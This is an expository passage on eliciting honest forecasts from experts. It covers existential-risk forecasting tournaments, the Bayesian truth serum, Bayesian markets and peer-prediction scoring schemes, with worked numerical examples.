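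These admissions are direct evidence of herding in the strict sense, which the payments encouraged. The platform may have made the herding worse by showing forecasters their own team's median, which an organiser could easily hide. Still, most of the forecasters said they had been honest throughout, although they stood to gain money by shading their answers. They may have cared about the truth for its own sake, or they may have expected the other team's view to match their own.

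### Asking for both numbers

An organiser can avoid some of this trouble by asking each expert both what she believes and what she expects the others to say, as Palley and Soll proposed. The panel member can then honestly answer 30% to the first question and 10% to the second. If the organiser pays her only for the second answer, she has no need to move the first towards the consensus. A small exception arises if she is predicting the median of a group that includes her, because her first answer might affect it slightly.

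The drawback is that the expert now earns nothing for her first answer, her own estimate, which the organiser cares about most. The organiser has to hope that predicting her colleagues will also improve that estimate, and that she will report it honestly without being paid to.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended scoring forecasters on their predictions of one another in studies of threats to humanity's survival. Ordinary scoring is especially difficult for such threats. Lehmann notes that experts have little interest in a reward that would arrive after a global catastrophe. Forecasters who expect to collect a reward only if the world survives do best by predicting survival with certainty.

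The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers offered bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts and for writing persuasive explanations.

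The organisers published the main results in 2023, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who were best at predicting others put the risk of extinction at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

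One interpretation is that people who predict others well understand both sides of the argument, so their own estimates deserve more trust. *The Returns to Science* calls this plausible. However, the same pattern could arise if people assume that others think somewhat like them.

Suppose the median estimate in a group is 1%, and everybody guesses that the median is halfway between its true value and their own estimate. Someone who believes 0.4% will guess 0.7%, missing by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who believes 7% will guess 4%, missing by 3 points. Both have made the same mistake, but the second looks ten times worse at predicting others. An estimate can be many points above 1% but at most one point below it, so measuring errors in percentage points would make people with low estimates look perceptive.

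Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people strongly concerned about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They may have misjudged their colleagues without being wrong about AI, since members of a minority can be right and still fail to predict what the majority thinks.

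Few of the experts and superforecasters changed their minds during four months of discussion, and their estimates didn't converge much. They could read one another's arguments, and they could earn money by persuading others and by predicting one another's answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. One participant blamed strong team identities for encouraging stubbornness.

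The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares participants' forecasts with what happened on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups had expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

The errors about AI were large. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a summary by the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average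 chance of 25%, and superforecasters about 10%.

The median of participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But individuals didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or figures that change slowly.

The report found no significant relationship between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This weakens any argument that the low estimates must be right because the best forecasters hold them, but it doesn't show whether people who predict others well are better judges of long-term risk. Testing that would require outcomes for the long-term questions, or at least for more of the medium-term ones. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

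### When a predicted vote looks like a belief

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, and asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

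The institute's report initially presented this as a probability, saying that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the experts had not been asked for a probability. Their answers depended both on what they expected from AI and on how they expected the panel to judge it.

One critic gave an example. Suppose an expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks there is a 90% chance that most of the panel will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance that most will say so if it isn't. The probability that most of the panel will say "rapid" is then

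0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

The expert believes that rapid progress is only 23% likely, but if she is asked how likely the panel's majority is to say "rapid", she should answer 36%. The two figures would differ even if the panel had no bias towards "rapid". If the majority were 10% likely to be wrong in either direction, she should answer 28%.

The survey asked for a share of the panel, not for the probability of a majority, which adds a further complication. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and the expert thinks that 49 of them will say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 will say so if it isn't. If the organisers score her by squared error, she should give the average she expects:

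0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 people

That is 37% of the panel. (The critic gave 35%, which doesn't follow from these numbers.) If the organisers score her by absolute error, she should instead give the median, which is 13 people, or 23%. This equals her own belief only by coincidence, because her best answer would still be 13 people if she thought rapid progress had a 5% or 45% chance.

For the same reason, we can learn little about experts' beliefs from the reported average. Suppose an expert scored by squared error answers 23%. If she expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" when "rapid" is true and 20% to say it when it is false, her belief must be about 4%. If she expects 10% instead of 20% in the false case, her belief must be about 16%. If she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, her belief is 23%.

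Few people are likely to have made these calculations in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Another critic wondered how to answer if he thought there was a 51% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone would say "rapid", and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. He could say 51%, to reflect his uncertainty, or 100%, because that was the most likely vote. The published average probably mixes answers based on several readings of the question.

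The organisers defended the design by saying they wanted a question they could eventually score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also trusted the panel as a whole more than any one member. They argued that if a stubborn expert is going to say "rapid" whatever happens, asking him what his colleagues will say separates his view from theirs and gives the organisers a prediction they can reward.

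The argument is a reasonable one for asking experts to predict the panel's verdict, but it doesn't justify asking only that. An expert who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognise it, or that the panel will choose at random whatever happens. A critic therefore recommended asking each expert for both her own probability of rapid progress and her prediction of the verdict. The Persuasion Tournament had already asked people separately for their own forecasts and their predictions of other people's forecasts.

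The organisers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. They also agreed to clarify that the question was about which scenario would best match reality, since events could fall short of the rapid scenario and still be closer to it than to the other two. They maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which also relied on other questions.

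Experts have less reason to leave out private evidence when they predict a panel's future verdict than when they predict what another team thinks today. By the end of 2030, the panel will have seen what AI can do, so an expert with private evidence of rapid progress can expect her colleagues to have caught up. Astral Codex Ten suggested using this idea for very distant questions. People could bet on a market's estimate in five years' time, when traders will know more, and those traders could bet on a later estimate, and so on until the answer was known.

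The Forecasting Research Institute used a panel vote again in a survey that it ran in April and May 2026 and published that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80% and, assuming that the panel does agree, expected it to do so in 2050.

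This question is clearer than the 2025 one, because it asks for a probability and the report's text describes it accurately. But the report's heading says that most experts expect AGI before 2100, which is still not quite what they were asked. An expert who is certain that AGI will arrive might answer 80% because she isn't sure that a majority will ever accept that it has. Another might think AGI is only 75% likely and still answer 80%, because she gives the panel a 95% chance of recognising AGI if it arrives and a 35% chance of announcing it by mistake before 2100 if it doesn't.

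## How does the Bayesian truth serum reward a minority view?

An organiser can ask experts what they believe and what they expect their colleagues to say. If the organiser will never learn the right answer, it is easy to reward the predictions but hard to reward the beliefs. Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way to reward both in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Under the Bayesian truth serum, an expert scores well if her answer is more common than the group predicted, even if most of the group disagrees with her.

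Each expert picks one answer from a list and predicts what share of the group will pick each answer. Write aₖ for the actual share who pick answer k, gₖ for the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yₖ for the expert's own prediction of it. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) In the form given in Prelec's slides *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (2019), an expert who picks answer k receives

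log(aₖ / gₖ) + the sum over all answers j of aⱼ × log(yⱼ / aⱼ)

The part before the plus sign is her information score. If 20% of the group say "no" and the mean prediction was 10%, everyone who said "no" gets log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The rest is her prediction score, which is zero if she predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise. The prediction score is proper, so she does best by predicting the shares she expects. In a large group, her own answer and prediction barely affect the shares and means, so she can choose each separately.

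### Why her own view should be surprisingly common

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with a survey asking whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so tend to give higher estimates of how common it is. Suppose one of them believes that 20% of taxpayers exaggerate and expects honest taxpayers to estimate 10%. She then expects the group's mean prediction to fall between 10% and 20%. Because this is below her own estimate of 20%, she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, even though she knows she is in the minority. An honest taxpayer reasons in the same way about "no".

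Suppose the finance ministry asks a large group of economists whether a rescue fund would have prevented most of the last decade's bank failures. Either 90% or 60% of them privately think "yes", and before considering their own opinions, they all regard these two splits as equally likely.

An economist who thinks "no" can treat her own opinion as evidence. She was four times as likely to think "no" under the 60% split, where 40% do, as under the 90% split, where 10% do. She therefore puts the chance of the 60% split at 80%, and predicts that the share saying "yes" will be

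0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

An economist who thinks "yes" puts the chance of the 90% split at 60%, and by the same method predicts 78%.

If the ministry paid the "no" economist for matching a random colleague, she would say "yes", because that would give her a 66% chance of a match instead of 34%. Under the serum, an answer's score depends on how its actual share compares with its predicted share. Suppose the split is 60–40 and everyone is honest. The 60% who say "yes" predict that 22% will say "no", and the 40% who say "no" predict that 34% will. The geometric mean of these predictions is 0.22⁰·⁶ × 0.34⁰·⁴, or 26%. Since 40% actually say "no", that answer scores log(0.40/0.26), or +0.42. The other scores are calculated the same way.

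| Answer | Score if 90% think "yes" | Score if 60% think "yes" | What a "no" economist expects | What a "yes" economist expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.16 | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| "No" | −0.83 | +0.42 | +0.17 | −0.33 |

Both economists expect most of the group to say "yes". The "no" economist gives the two splits probabilities of 20% and 80%, so she expects a score of 0.2 × (−0.83) + 0.8 × 0.42, or +0.17, if she says "no", and −0.12 if she says "yes". The "yes" economist gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and also expects a higher score from answering honestly.

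### Why this works beyond the example

The geometric mean makes the information score equal to the average score an expert would receive if the organiser compared the actual share with each colleague's prediction in turn. For example, if a colleague who thinks "yes" predicts 22% for "no", and the answers split 60–40 in favour of "yes", the actual share of "no" is 1.82 times his prediction (40/22).

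The same factor measures how strong a "no" would have been as evidence for him. Learning that one other economist thought "no" would have raised his probability for the 60–40 split from 40% to 73%, again a factor of 1.82. Bayes' rule guarantees that the two factors match, as long as the economists' opinions are independent once the split is known.

An expert's information score therefore measures how much her answer would have improved her colleagues' forecasts of the split, judged by the logarithmic score. Because the logarithmic score is proper, she should expect those forecasts to score best when they are based on her real opinion. A false answer would be misleading evidence, so she should expect it to score worse.

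### What a high score says about who is right

Prelec showed that when everyone is honest, each expert's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual split, plus the same constant for everyone. In the example, if the split is 60–40, the "no" economists' total is +0.42 and the "yes" economists' is −0.28. The gap is log 2 because the "no" economists thought this split twice as likely (80% against 40%).

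The scores therefore rank the economists by how well they judged opinion in their profession, which may not show who is right about the rescue fund. Suppose everyone agrees that the evidence would have convinced 90% of economists if such funds worked and 60% if they didn't. A 60–40 split would then show that the fund would have failed, and the high-scoring minority would be right. But if the split could have arisen because half the profession trained under the same sceptical professor, the scores wouldn't show whether the fund would have worked. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which selects the answer that most exceeds its predicted share, depends on the same link between the split and the truth.

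A low score doesn't show that someone lied. Weaver and Prelec compare it to a wrong exam answer, which doesn't mean the student intended to get it wrong.

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, asked whether a different scheme could rank experts differently. They considered schemes in which honesty is an equilibrium, the organiser does not need to know the experts' prior beliefs, and honest experts' payments depend only on the probabilities they gave to the true state of affairs. They proved that every such scheme ranks the experts by those probabilities. Under some further conditions, the payments must also be logarithmic, as they are under the serum.

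### The expert whose view is hers alone

Prelec's proof assumes a common prior, so everyone who gives the same answer should also make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec doubt that this holds in real surveys, where predictions vary considerably among people who give the same answer. They also doubt that people have any "prior" belief about a question that is independent of their own opinion on it.

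Suppose an economist thought "yes", like most of her colleagues, but now thinks "no" because a former official showed her confidential figures. Nobody else has seen the figures, so she learns nothing about her colleagues' views from changing her mind, and she still expects 78% of them to say "yes". She therefore has the same expected scores as a "yes" economist, +0.02 for "yes" and −0.33 for "no". Her expected score is higher if she says "yes", even though she now believes "no".

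In this example, an expert should say "no" only if she thinks the 60–40 split is more than about 62% likely, whatever she thinks of the fund. The serum protects a dissenter who takes her own doubts as a sign that other people share them, but not one who knows that her view is idiosyncratic.

For a group that mixes experts and non-experts, Prelec suggests making expertise part of the answer, so that people choose among "expert, yes", "expert, no", "non-expert, yes" and "non-expert, no". This could help if several insiders had seen the figures and the whole group knew that such insiders existed. It would do little for an economist who was the only insider.

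Under the serum, experts also have to choose an answer from a list, while many of them hold a probability. The ministry could offer ranges, such as 0–20% and 20–40%. But the panel member who believes 30% because of a former auditor would then choose the same range as someone who reached 30% from the published accounts, even though the two might expect very different answers from their colleagues.

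### Other ways the incentive can fail

The method works only if people's own answers affect their predictions. If the ministry has just published a reliable poll showing that 75% of economists think "yes", everyone will predict 75%. Both answers will then be as common as predicted and score zero. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, give gender as an example of a characteristic whose distribution is well known. They suggest combining it with something less familiar, such as a favourite drink, and asking people to predict the joint distribution.

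There is good evidence that people who hold an opinion usually predict that more others share it than people who don't hold it do. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would agree to than students who refused. Psychologists named this the "false consensus effect", and dozens of studies have replicated it. Dawes later argued that it can be rational, since a person's own opinion is a sample of one from the group. But Engelmann and Strobel (2000) told participants what a few randomly chosen peers preferred, and found that participants gave their own preferences no extra weight and often gave them too little. The members of a standing committee, who know one another's opinions well, might learn almost nothing about the group from their own opinions.

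The group also has to be large, but the organiser can't know how large because that depends on the experts' prior beliefs. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper) gives an example with three people who have each had a good or a bad experience. There is a 70% chance that 80% of all experiences are good, and a 30% chance that only 10% are. Someone with a good experience expects a total score of −0.45 if she reports it honestly and +0.30 if she says it was bad.

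The cause is a correction in the formula for small groups. The formula adds one imaginary answer of each kind to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and in a group of three it counts only one real answer alongside them. If that answer is "good", the share of "good" answers is two thirds, which is below the 76% that someone with a good experience predicts. "Good" is then treated as surprisingly rare, even though the only person counted said it. In a very large group, someone with the same beliefs would do best to answer honestly.

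Honesty is also only an equilibrium, so whether it is an expert's best choice depends on what she thinks the others will do. Suppose half the economists who think "no" will say "yes" to avoid trouble. If everybody expects this, they will predict fewer "no" answers, and an economist who thinks "no" will still do better by saying so, with an expected score of +0.17 against −0.05 for "yes". But if only she has noticed the pressure, she will expect the share of "no" answers to fall well below what the others predict. Her expected score is then −0.52 for "no" and +0.12 for "yes".

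Honesty is one of several equilibria. If everyone who thinks "yes" says "no" and everyone who thinks "no" says "yes", the scores are the same as when they are all honest. Cvitanić and colleagues proved that in a very large group every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each person would lose by changing her answer, is either honest or a relabelling of this kind. Other equilibria are not strict. In one, everyone tosses a coin and predicts an even split, so every answer scores zero and nobody gains by being honest instead. The experts as a group also have no reason to avoid this, because their scores always add up to zero.

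As with the Brier score, a wish to please the chairman can outweigh the payment. In the rescue fund example, a "no" economist gains about 0.30 points by answering honestly. If she would give up $100 to avoid contradicting him, each point would have to pay about $340 to make honesty worthwhile.

### Versions for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people. Suppose Anna, Beth and Carl have the same beliefs as the economists in the example, and Anna thinks "no". The organiser takes Beth's prediction of the share of "yes" answers and finds its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. He lowers the prediction by that distance if Anna says "no" and raises it by that distance if she says "yes". He then uses the Brier score to grade the adjusted prediction as a forecast of Carl's answer.

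If Beth thinks "yes", she predicts 78%. Anna's answer moves this to 56% if she says "no" or to 100% if she says "yes". Anna can work out that, if Beth thinks "yes", the chance that Carl does too is 68%. That is closer to 56% than to 100%, so "no" is the better answer. If Beth thinks "no", Anna's answer moves the prediction to 32% or 100%, and the chance that Carl thinks "yes" is 62%. "No" again gives the closer figure, so Anna should answer honestly whatever Beth thinks.

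The Brier score is essential here because it always gives the better expected score to the forecast closer to a person's belief. The logarithmic score doesn't always do this. Anna also receives a Brier score for her prediction of Carl's answer. In the three-person example where the original serum failed, the expected information score under this version is 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a false one. Payments are never negative, and a prediction of 0% or 100% causes no problems, whereas under the original serum it can make a score infinitely bad.

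*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the method to questions with more than two answers and uses a simpler payment. An expert is paid for her answer only if it matches that of one randomly assigned colleague. The payment is 1 divided by the share of experts he predicted would give that answer. She also earns a proper score for her own prediction.

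In the rescue fund example, matching a colleague on "yes" pays 1/0.78, or 1.28, and matching on "no" pays 1/0.34, or 2.94. The "no" economist has a 34% chance of matching on "no", so she expects to earn 1 by saying "no". If she says "yes", she expects 0.66/0.78, or 0.85. The higher payment for matching on "no" makes up for the lower chance of a match. The payment can also become very large, since matching on an answer that the colleague expected 1% of the group to give pays 100.

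The method requires people who hold a view to expect it to be more common than everyone else expects it to be. With two answers, this follows from the serum's usual assumptions, but with three it may not. Suppose the ministry offers the answers "yes", "probably not" and "definitely not", and the profession is equally likely to be sceptical or confident. In a sceptical profession, 40% think "probably not" and 20% think "definitely not". In a confident one, 20% think "probably not" and 2% think "definitely not".

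An economist who thinks "definitely not" can be 91% sure that the profession is sceptical, and expects 38% to say "probably not". Economists who think "probably not" are less sure that the profession is sceptical, and expect only 33% to give that answer. The "definitely not" economist therefore expects to earn 1 if she answers honestly and 0.38/0.33, or about 1.15, if she says "probably not".

Radanovic and Faltings proved that some extra condition is needed when there are three or more answers and the organiser scores answers and predictions separately. If the organiser asked only for answers, no payment scheme could guarantee that honesty was an equilibrium, even if this condition held.

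A year later, they avoided the condition by scoring the answer and the prediction together. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) describes a scheme that penalizes an expert for giving the same answer as a colleague but a noticeably different prediction. A "no" economist who said "yes" while predicting 66% would stand out among "yes" economists who had predicted 78%. The scheme can handle numerical answers and some differences in prior beliefs. But according to Cvitanić and colleagues, it also has dishonest equilibria with higher payoffs than the honest one.

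### Trading instead of predicting

Many people find it hard to predict percentages, and the serum's formula is difficult to explain. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaced the prediction with a decision to buy or sell. The organiser creates an asset that pays a dollar multiplied by the share of people who say "yes". Anyone who says "yes" may buy it and anyone who says "no" may sell it, at a price drawn at random. They trade with the organiser, who deals with one side only if most people on the other side are also willing to trade.

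In the rescue fund example, "yes" economists expect the asset to be worth 78 cents and "no" economists expect 66 cents. Most people on both sides will trade only at a price between these figures. At 72 cents, a "no" economist expects to make 6 cents by selling. If she had said "yes", she could only have bought, and she would have expected a loss at any price where trade was possible.

The incentive in this example is weak. An honest answer earns a "no" economist about 0.7 cents, averaged over all possible prices, because most prices lead to no trade. An asset worth up to $100 would raise this to 72 cents. The organiser has to subsidise the market and could lose up to a dollar per person with the one-dollar asset.

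In return, anyone can check the payments, and no one has to state a probability. If everyone gives the same answer, there is no trade and nobody earns anything. This gives the group a reason to be honest that it doesn't have under the original serum. A version for as few as four people bases each person's asset on the answers of three others, and cancels the trade if those three agree.

Like the scheme of Witkowski and Parkes, a Bayesian market handles only yes-or-no questions. It also fails when experts and non-experts who give the same answer make different predictions about how the group will answer. For example, the economist with the confidential figures thinks the asset is worth 78 cents, so she would say "yes" in order to buy it.

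In *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (2024), Baillon, Peker and van der Zee developed a version of the market in which people first decide whether to make the effort to gather evidence, and found an equilibrium in which they do. In *Follow the money, not the majority* (2025), Baillon, Tereick and Wang adapted the market to combine people's evidence about events whose outcome will never be known.

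### Joining the people who think alike

Cvitanić and colleagues simplified the serum in another way, called choice-matching. Everyone answers the question, and some people also predict the distribution of answers. A person's payment is a weighted average of her own prediction score and the average prediction score of the others who gave the same answer. She earns nothing unless at least one other person has chosen each possible answer.

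The "no" economist thinks 66% is the best prediction. She expects other "no" economists to predict 66% and "yes" economists to predict 78%, so she wants the organiser to place her with the "no" group. The same principle works for any number of possible answers. Most people don't need to make a prediction, because the organiser can pay them entirely according to the predictions of those who gave the same answer. The number of people who predict can be as low as the number of possible answers plus two.

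People who give the same answer need not make identical predictions, as long as their predictions are more like one another's than like those of people who give other answers. The economist with the confidential figures would again say "yes", because she agrees with the "yes" group's prediction. The scheme could go wrong if one group had a reputation for predicting well. In a survey about occupations, someone might claim to be a labour economist to share in that group's scores.

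Choice-matching can also work without predictions. Cvitanić and colleagues describe a company that wants honest ratings of a trial product. Each person rates the trial product and chooses a favourite from a list of existing products. She then receives either her favourite or the favourite of someone who gave the trial product the same rating. If people with similar tastes give similar ratings, someone who gives a false rating risks getting a product she doesn't want.

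This version could protect a person whose opinion is rare, because her reward depends on what the people who gave the same rating like, not on how many of them there are, as long as there is at least one. To use it with experts, a ministry would need a task in which the best choice depends on what they think about the question itself. If the question is whether a bank is sound, the experts could choose between the bank's bonds and the government's. An economist who privately expected the bank to fail would want government bonds, and so would want to be matched with others who doubted the bank. A suitable task is harder to think of when the question is what a rescue fund would have done.

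## Which other schemes reward honesty without a known answer?

The Bayesian truth serum asks experts to predict one another's answers because the organiser doesn't know how their opinions are related. An organiser who does know can make the predictions for them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) and called it peer prediction. Researchers now use the name for any scheme that rewards a report according to its statistical relation to other people's reports.

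Miller and colleagues designed peer prediction with online reviews in mind. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one, so she would hide hers if the site paid her to agree with the next buyer. Under peer prediction, she reports only her own experience. The site uses her report to calculate the probability that another buyer will report a good experience, then scores that probability against the other buyer's actual report with a proper scoring rule.

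The rescue fund example shows why this works. A "yes" economist expects 78% of her colleagues to think "yes", and a "no" economist expects 66%. Suppose the ministry knows this. When an economist answers, it records a forecast for her of the chance that a random colleague will say "yes", using 78% if she said "yes" and 66% if she said "no". It then gives her the Brier loss for that forecast, based on the colleague's answer. The last two columns assume that the colleague is honest.

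| Her answer | Loss if the colleague says "yes" | Loss if the colleague says "no" | What a "no" economist expects | What a "yes" economist expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.239 | 0.172 |
| "No" | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.224 | 0.186 |

Each economist expects a lower loss if she is honest, because the ministry then records the forecast she would have made herself. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the "no" economist does best by saying "no" even though she expects her colleague to say "yes".

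### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose instead that every economist always says "yes". Each then has a loss of 0.05, lower than the average of 0.18 under honesty. Anyone who switched to "no" would have a loss of 0.12, so this is an equilibrium too. Everyone saying "no" is a third equilibrium, but its loss of 0.44 is higher than under honesty.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) showed in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* how to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium for yes-or-no questions, by choosing the right proper score and slightly modifying the scheme. The organiser still has to know the prior, and one answer has to be more common than the other. Miller and colleagues suggest charging each person what somebody else earns, so the payments add up to zero and the group as a whole can't profit from collusion. But everyone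 saying "yes" would still be an equilibrium, and would pay the group no less than honesty.

The organiser has to know the prior, which is demanding. A site with thousands of past ratings can estimate how one person's rating relates to another's, but a ministry asking a single question about a rescue fund has no past data to use. If it gets the figures wrong, it can give experts a reason to lie. Under the Brier score, an economist expects to do better with whichever forecast is closer to her own expectation, so she should say "yes" if she expects more than 72% of her colleagues to say "yes", and "no" otherwise. If a recent scandal has led even economists who believe "yes" to expect only 70%, all of the economists should say "no".

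For the same reason, the economist who privately thinks "no" because she has seen confidential figures should say "yes", since she still expects 78% of her colleagues to say it. Miller and colleagues propose letting people report such information separately. She could then say "no" and tell the ministry that her reason has no bearing on what her colleagues think, and the ministry would score her on the 78% prediction. This works only if she can describe what she knows in a form the ministry can use in its calculations.

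### Comparing answers across questions

An organiser with many similar questions doesn't need to know the prior. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed rewarding two people when their answers to the same question match and penalising them when their answers to different questions match.

Suppose the ministry asks economists about rescue funds in many countries, and opinion on each is equally likely to split 90–10 or 60–40 in favour of "yes". An economist earns a dollar if her answer about one country matches a colleague's answer about the same country, and loses a dollar if it matches his answer about another country. If everyone always says "yes", she gains and loses a dollar every time, earning nothing. If everyone is honest, two economists agree 67% of the time about the same country and 62.5% of the time about different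 ones, so she earns 4.5 cents on average.

With the subtraction, honesty also pays for people who hold the minority view. An economist who thinks "no" about a country expects a 34% chance that her colleague agrees, but only a 25% chance that he says "no" about another country. She therefore expects to earn 9 cents by saying "no" and to lose 9 cents by saying "yes".

The calculation assumes that the questions are alike and independent, and that two experts are more likely to agree about the same question than about different ones. Kong and colleagues point out that experts are rewarded as much in a dishonest equilibrium as they are for honesty. In the example, this happens if everyone reverses every answer.

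A yes-or-no answer also leaves out much of what an expert knows, which can undermine these schemes. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) studied people who form a numerical impression but can report only "high" or "low". In their main example, each impression is a shared component plus an independent error, both normally distributed and of the same typical size.

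Suppose the ministry pays experts only for agreeing, and asks them to call a bank's risk "high" if their impression is above a threshold slightly higher than the average. An expert whose impression is just above the threshold thinks her colleague's is probably below it, so she says "low". This raises the threshold in practice, and an expert just above the new threshold then has the same reason to say "low". This continues until everyone says "low" about every bank.

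Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme prevents this collapse, but the ministry can no longer choose the threshold. Suppose "high" should cover the riskiest 10% of banks. An expert whose impression is just below that threshold sees a 23% chance that her colleague will say "high" about this bank and a 10% chance that he will say it about another, so she does best to say "high". As others do the same, the threshold falls until experts call half of all banks "high". Frongillo and colleagues found that the information people have often allows only one stable threshold, whatever the organiser asks for.

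### More than two answers

In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended the method to longer lists of answers with a scheme called correlated agreement. The scheme counts two answers as a match, even if they differ, when the pair appears more often on the same question than across different questions (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, 2025).

In the earlier example with the answers "yes", "probably not" and "definitely not", one economist thinks "probably not" and another "definitely not" on 8.4% of shared questions, compared with 6.6% of pairs of different questions. The scheme therefore counts these two answers as a match.

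An economist who thinks "definitely not" then earns the same by saying "probably not", so the payment neither encourages her to soften her answer, as one of the truth serums did, nor discourages her from doing so. If her colleague is honest, correlated agreement guarantees that honesty pays her at least as much as any other strategy, and more than any strategy that ignores the evidence. The organiser must know which answers tend to occur together, or have enough questions to estimate this accurately.

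Kong and Schoenebeck (2019) proposed a more general approach, which pays experts according to the mutual information between their answers, a measure of how much one person's answers reveal about another's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) describes the two properties such a measure needs. It must be zero when the answers are unrelated, and an expert must not be able to increase it, and therefore her pay, by distorting her own answers, for instance by merging two categories or answering at random.

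The best-known measure, devised by Claude Shannon, has both properties. But no fixed number of questions gives an unbiased estimate of it, so an organiser can't pay people exactly according to it.

Kong solved this problem in 2020 with the determinant mechanism. In its simplest form, two experts answer four yes-or-no questions, which the organiser divides into two pairs. For each pair, an expert scores 1 if both experts gave one "yes" and one "no" in the same order, −1 if they gave them in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. Her payment is the product of her two scores.

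A forecaster who always says "yes" earns nothing. If her colleague reverses all his answers, both of her scores change sign, but their product stays the same. Honesty is therefore a best choice for her whatever her colleague does, as long as he applies the same rule to every question. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior, but the questions must again be similar and independent.

But the incentive can be very weak. In the rescue fund example, honest economists average 0.045 on each pair, so their average payment is about 0.002. They earn exactly zero about 98% of the time. To make honesty worth a dollar on average, the ministry would have to let each economist win or lose about $490 the rest of the time.

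### How many questions are enough?

Aznag and colleagues proved that at least four yes-or-no questions are needed. With three or fewer, any payment that has both properties averages zero, whatever people know. With four or five, the determinant mechanism is the only option, apart from changes in the size of the payments, and other options appear at six.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends this to longer lists of answers. If both experts choose from n answers, the minimum is 2n questions, or ten for a five-point scale. If one expert uses a five-point scale and the other answers only "yes" or "no", every scheme of this kind pays the expert with the longer scale zero on average.

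The determinant mechanism may not create an incentive for honesty even when there are enough questions. In the example with three answers, the profession has only two possible moods, so the mechanism pays zero on average no matter how honest everyone is. Kong proved that every scheme with these guarantees and a fixed number of questions has the same limitation.

Aznag and colleagues avoided it by letting the number of questions vary at random. One of their schemes needs fewer than three questions on average, and any distortion that loses real information lowers the expert's expected payment.

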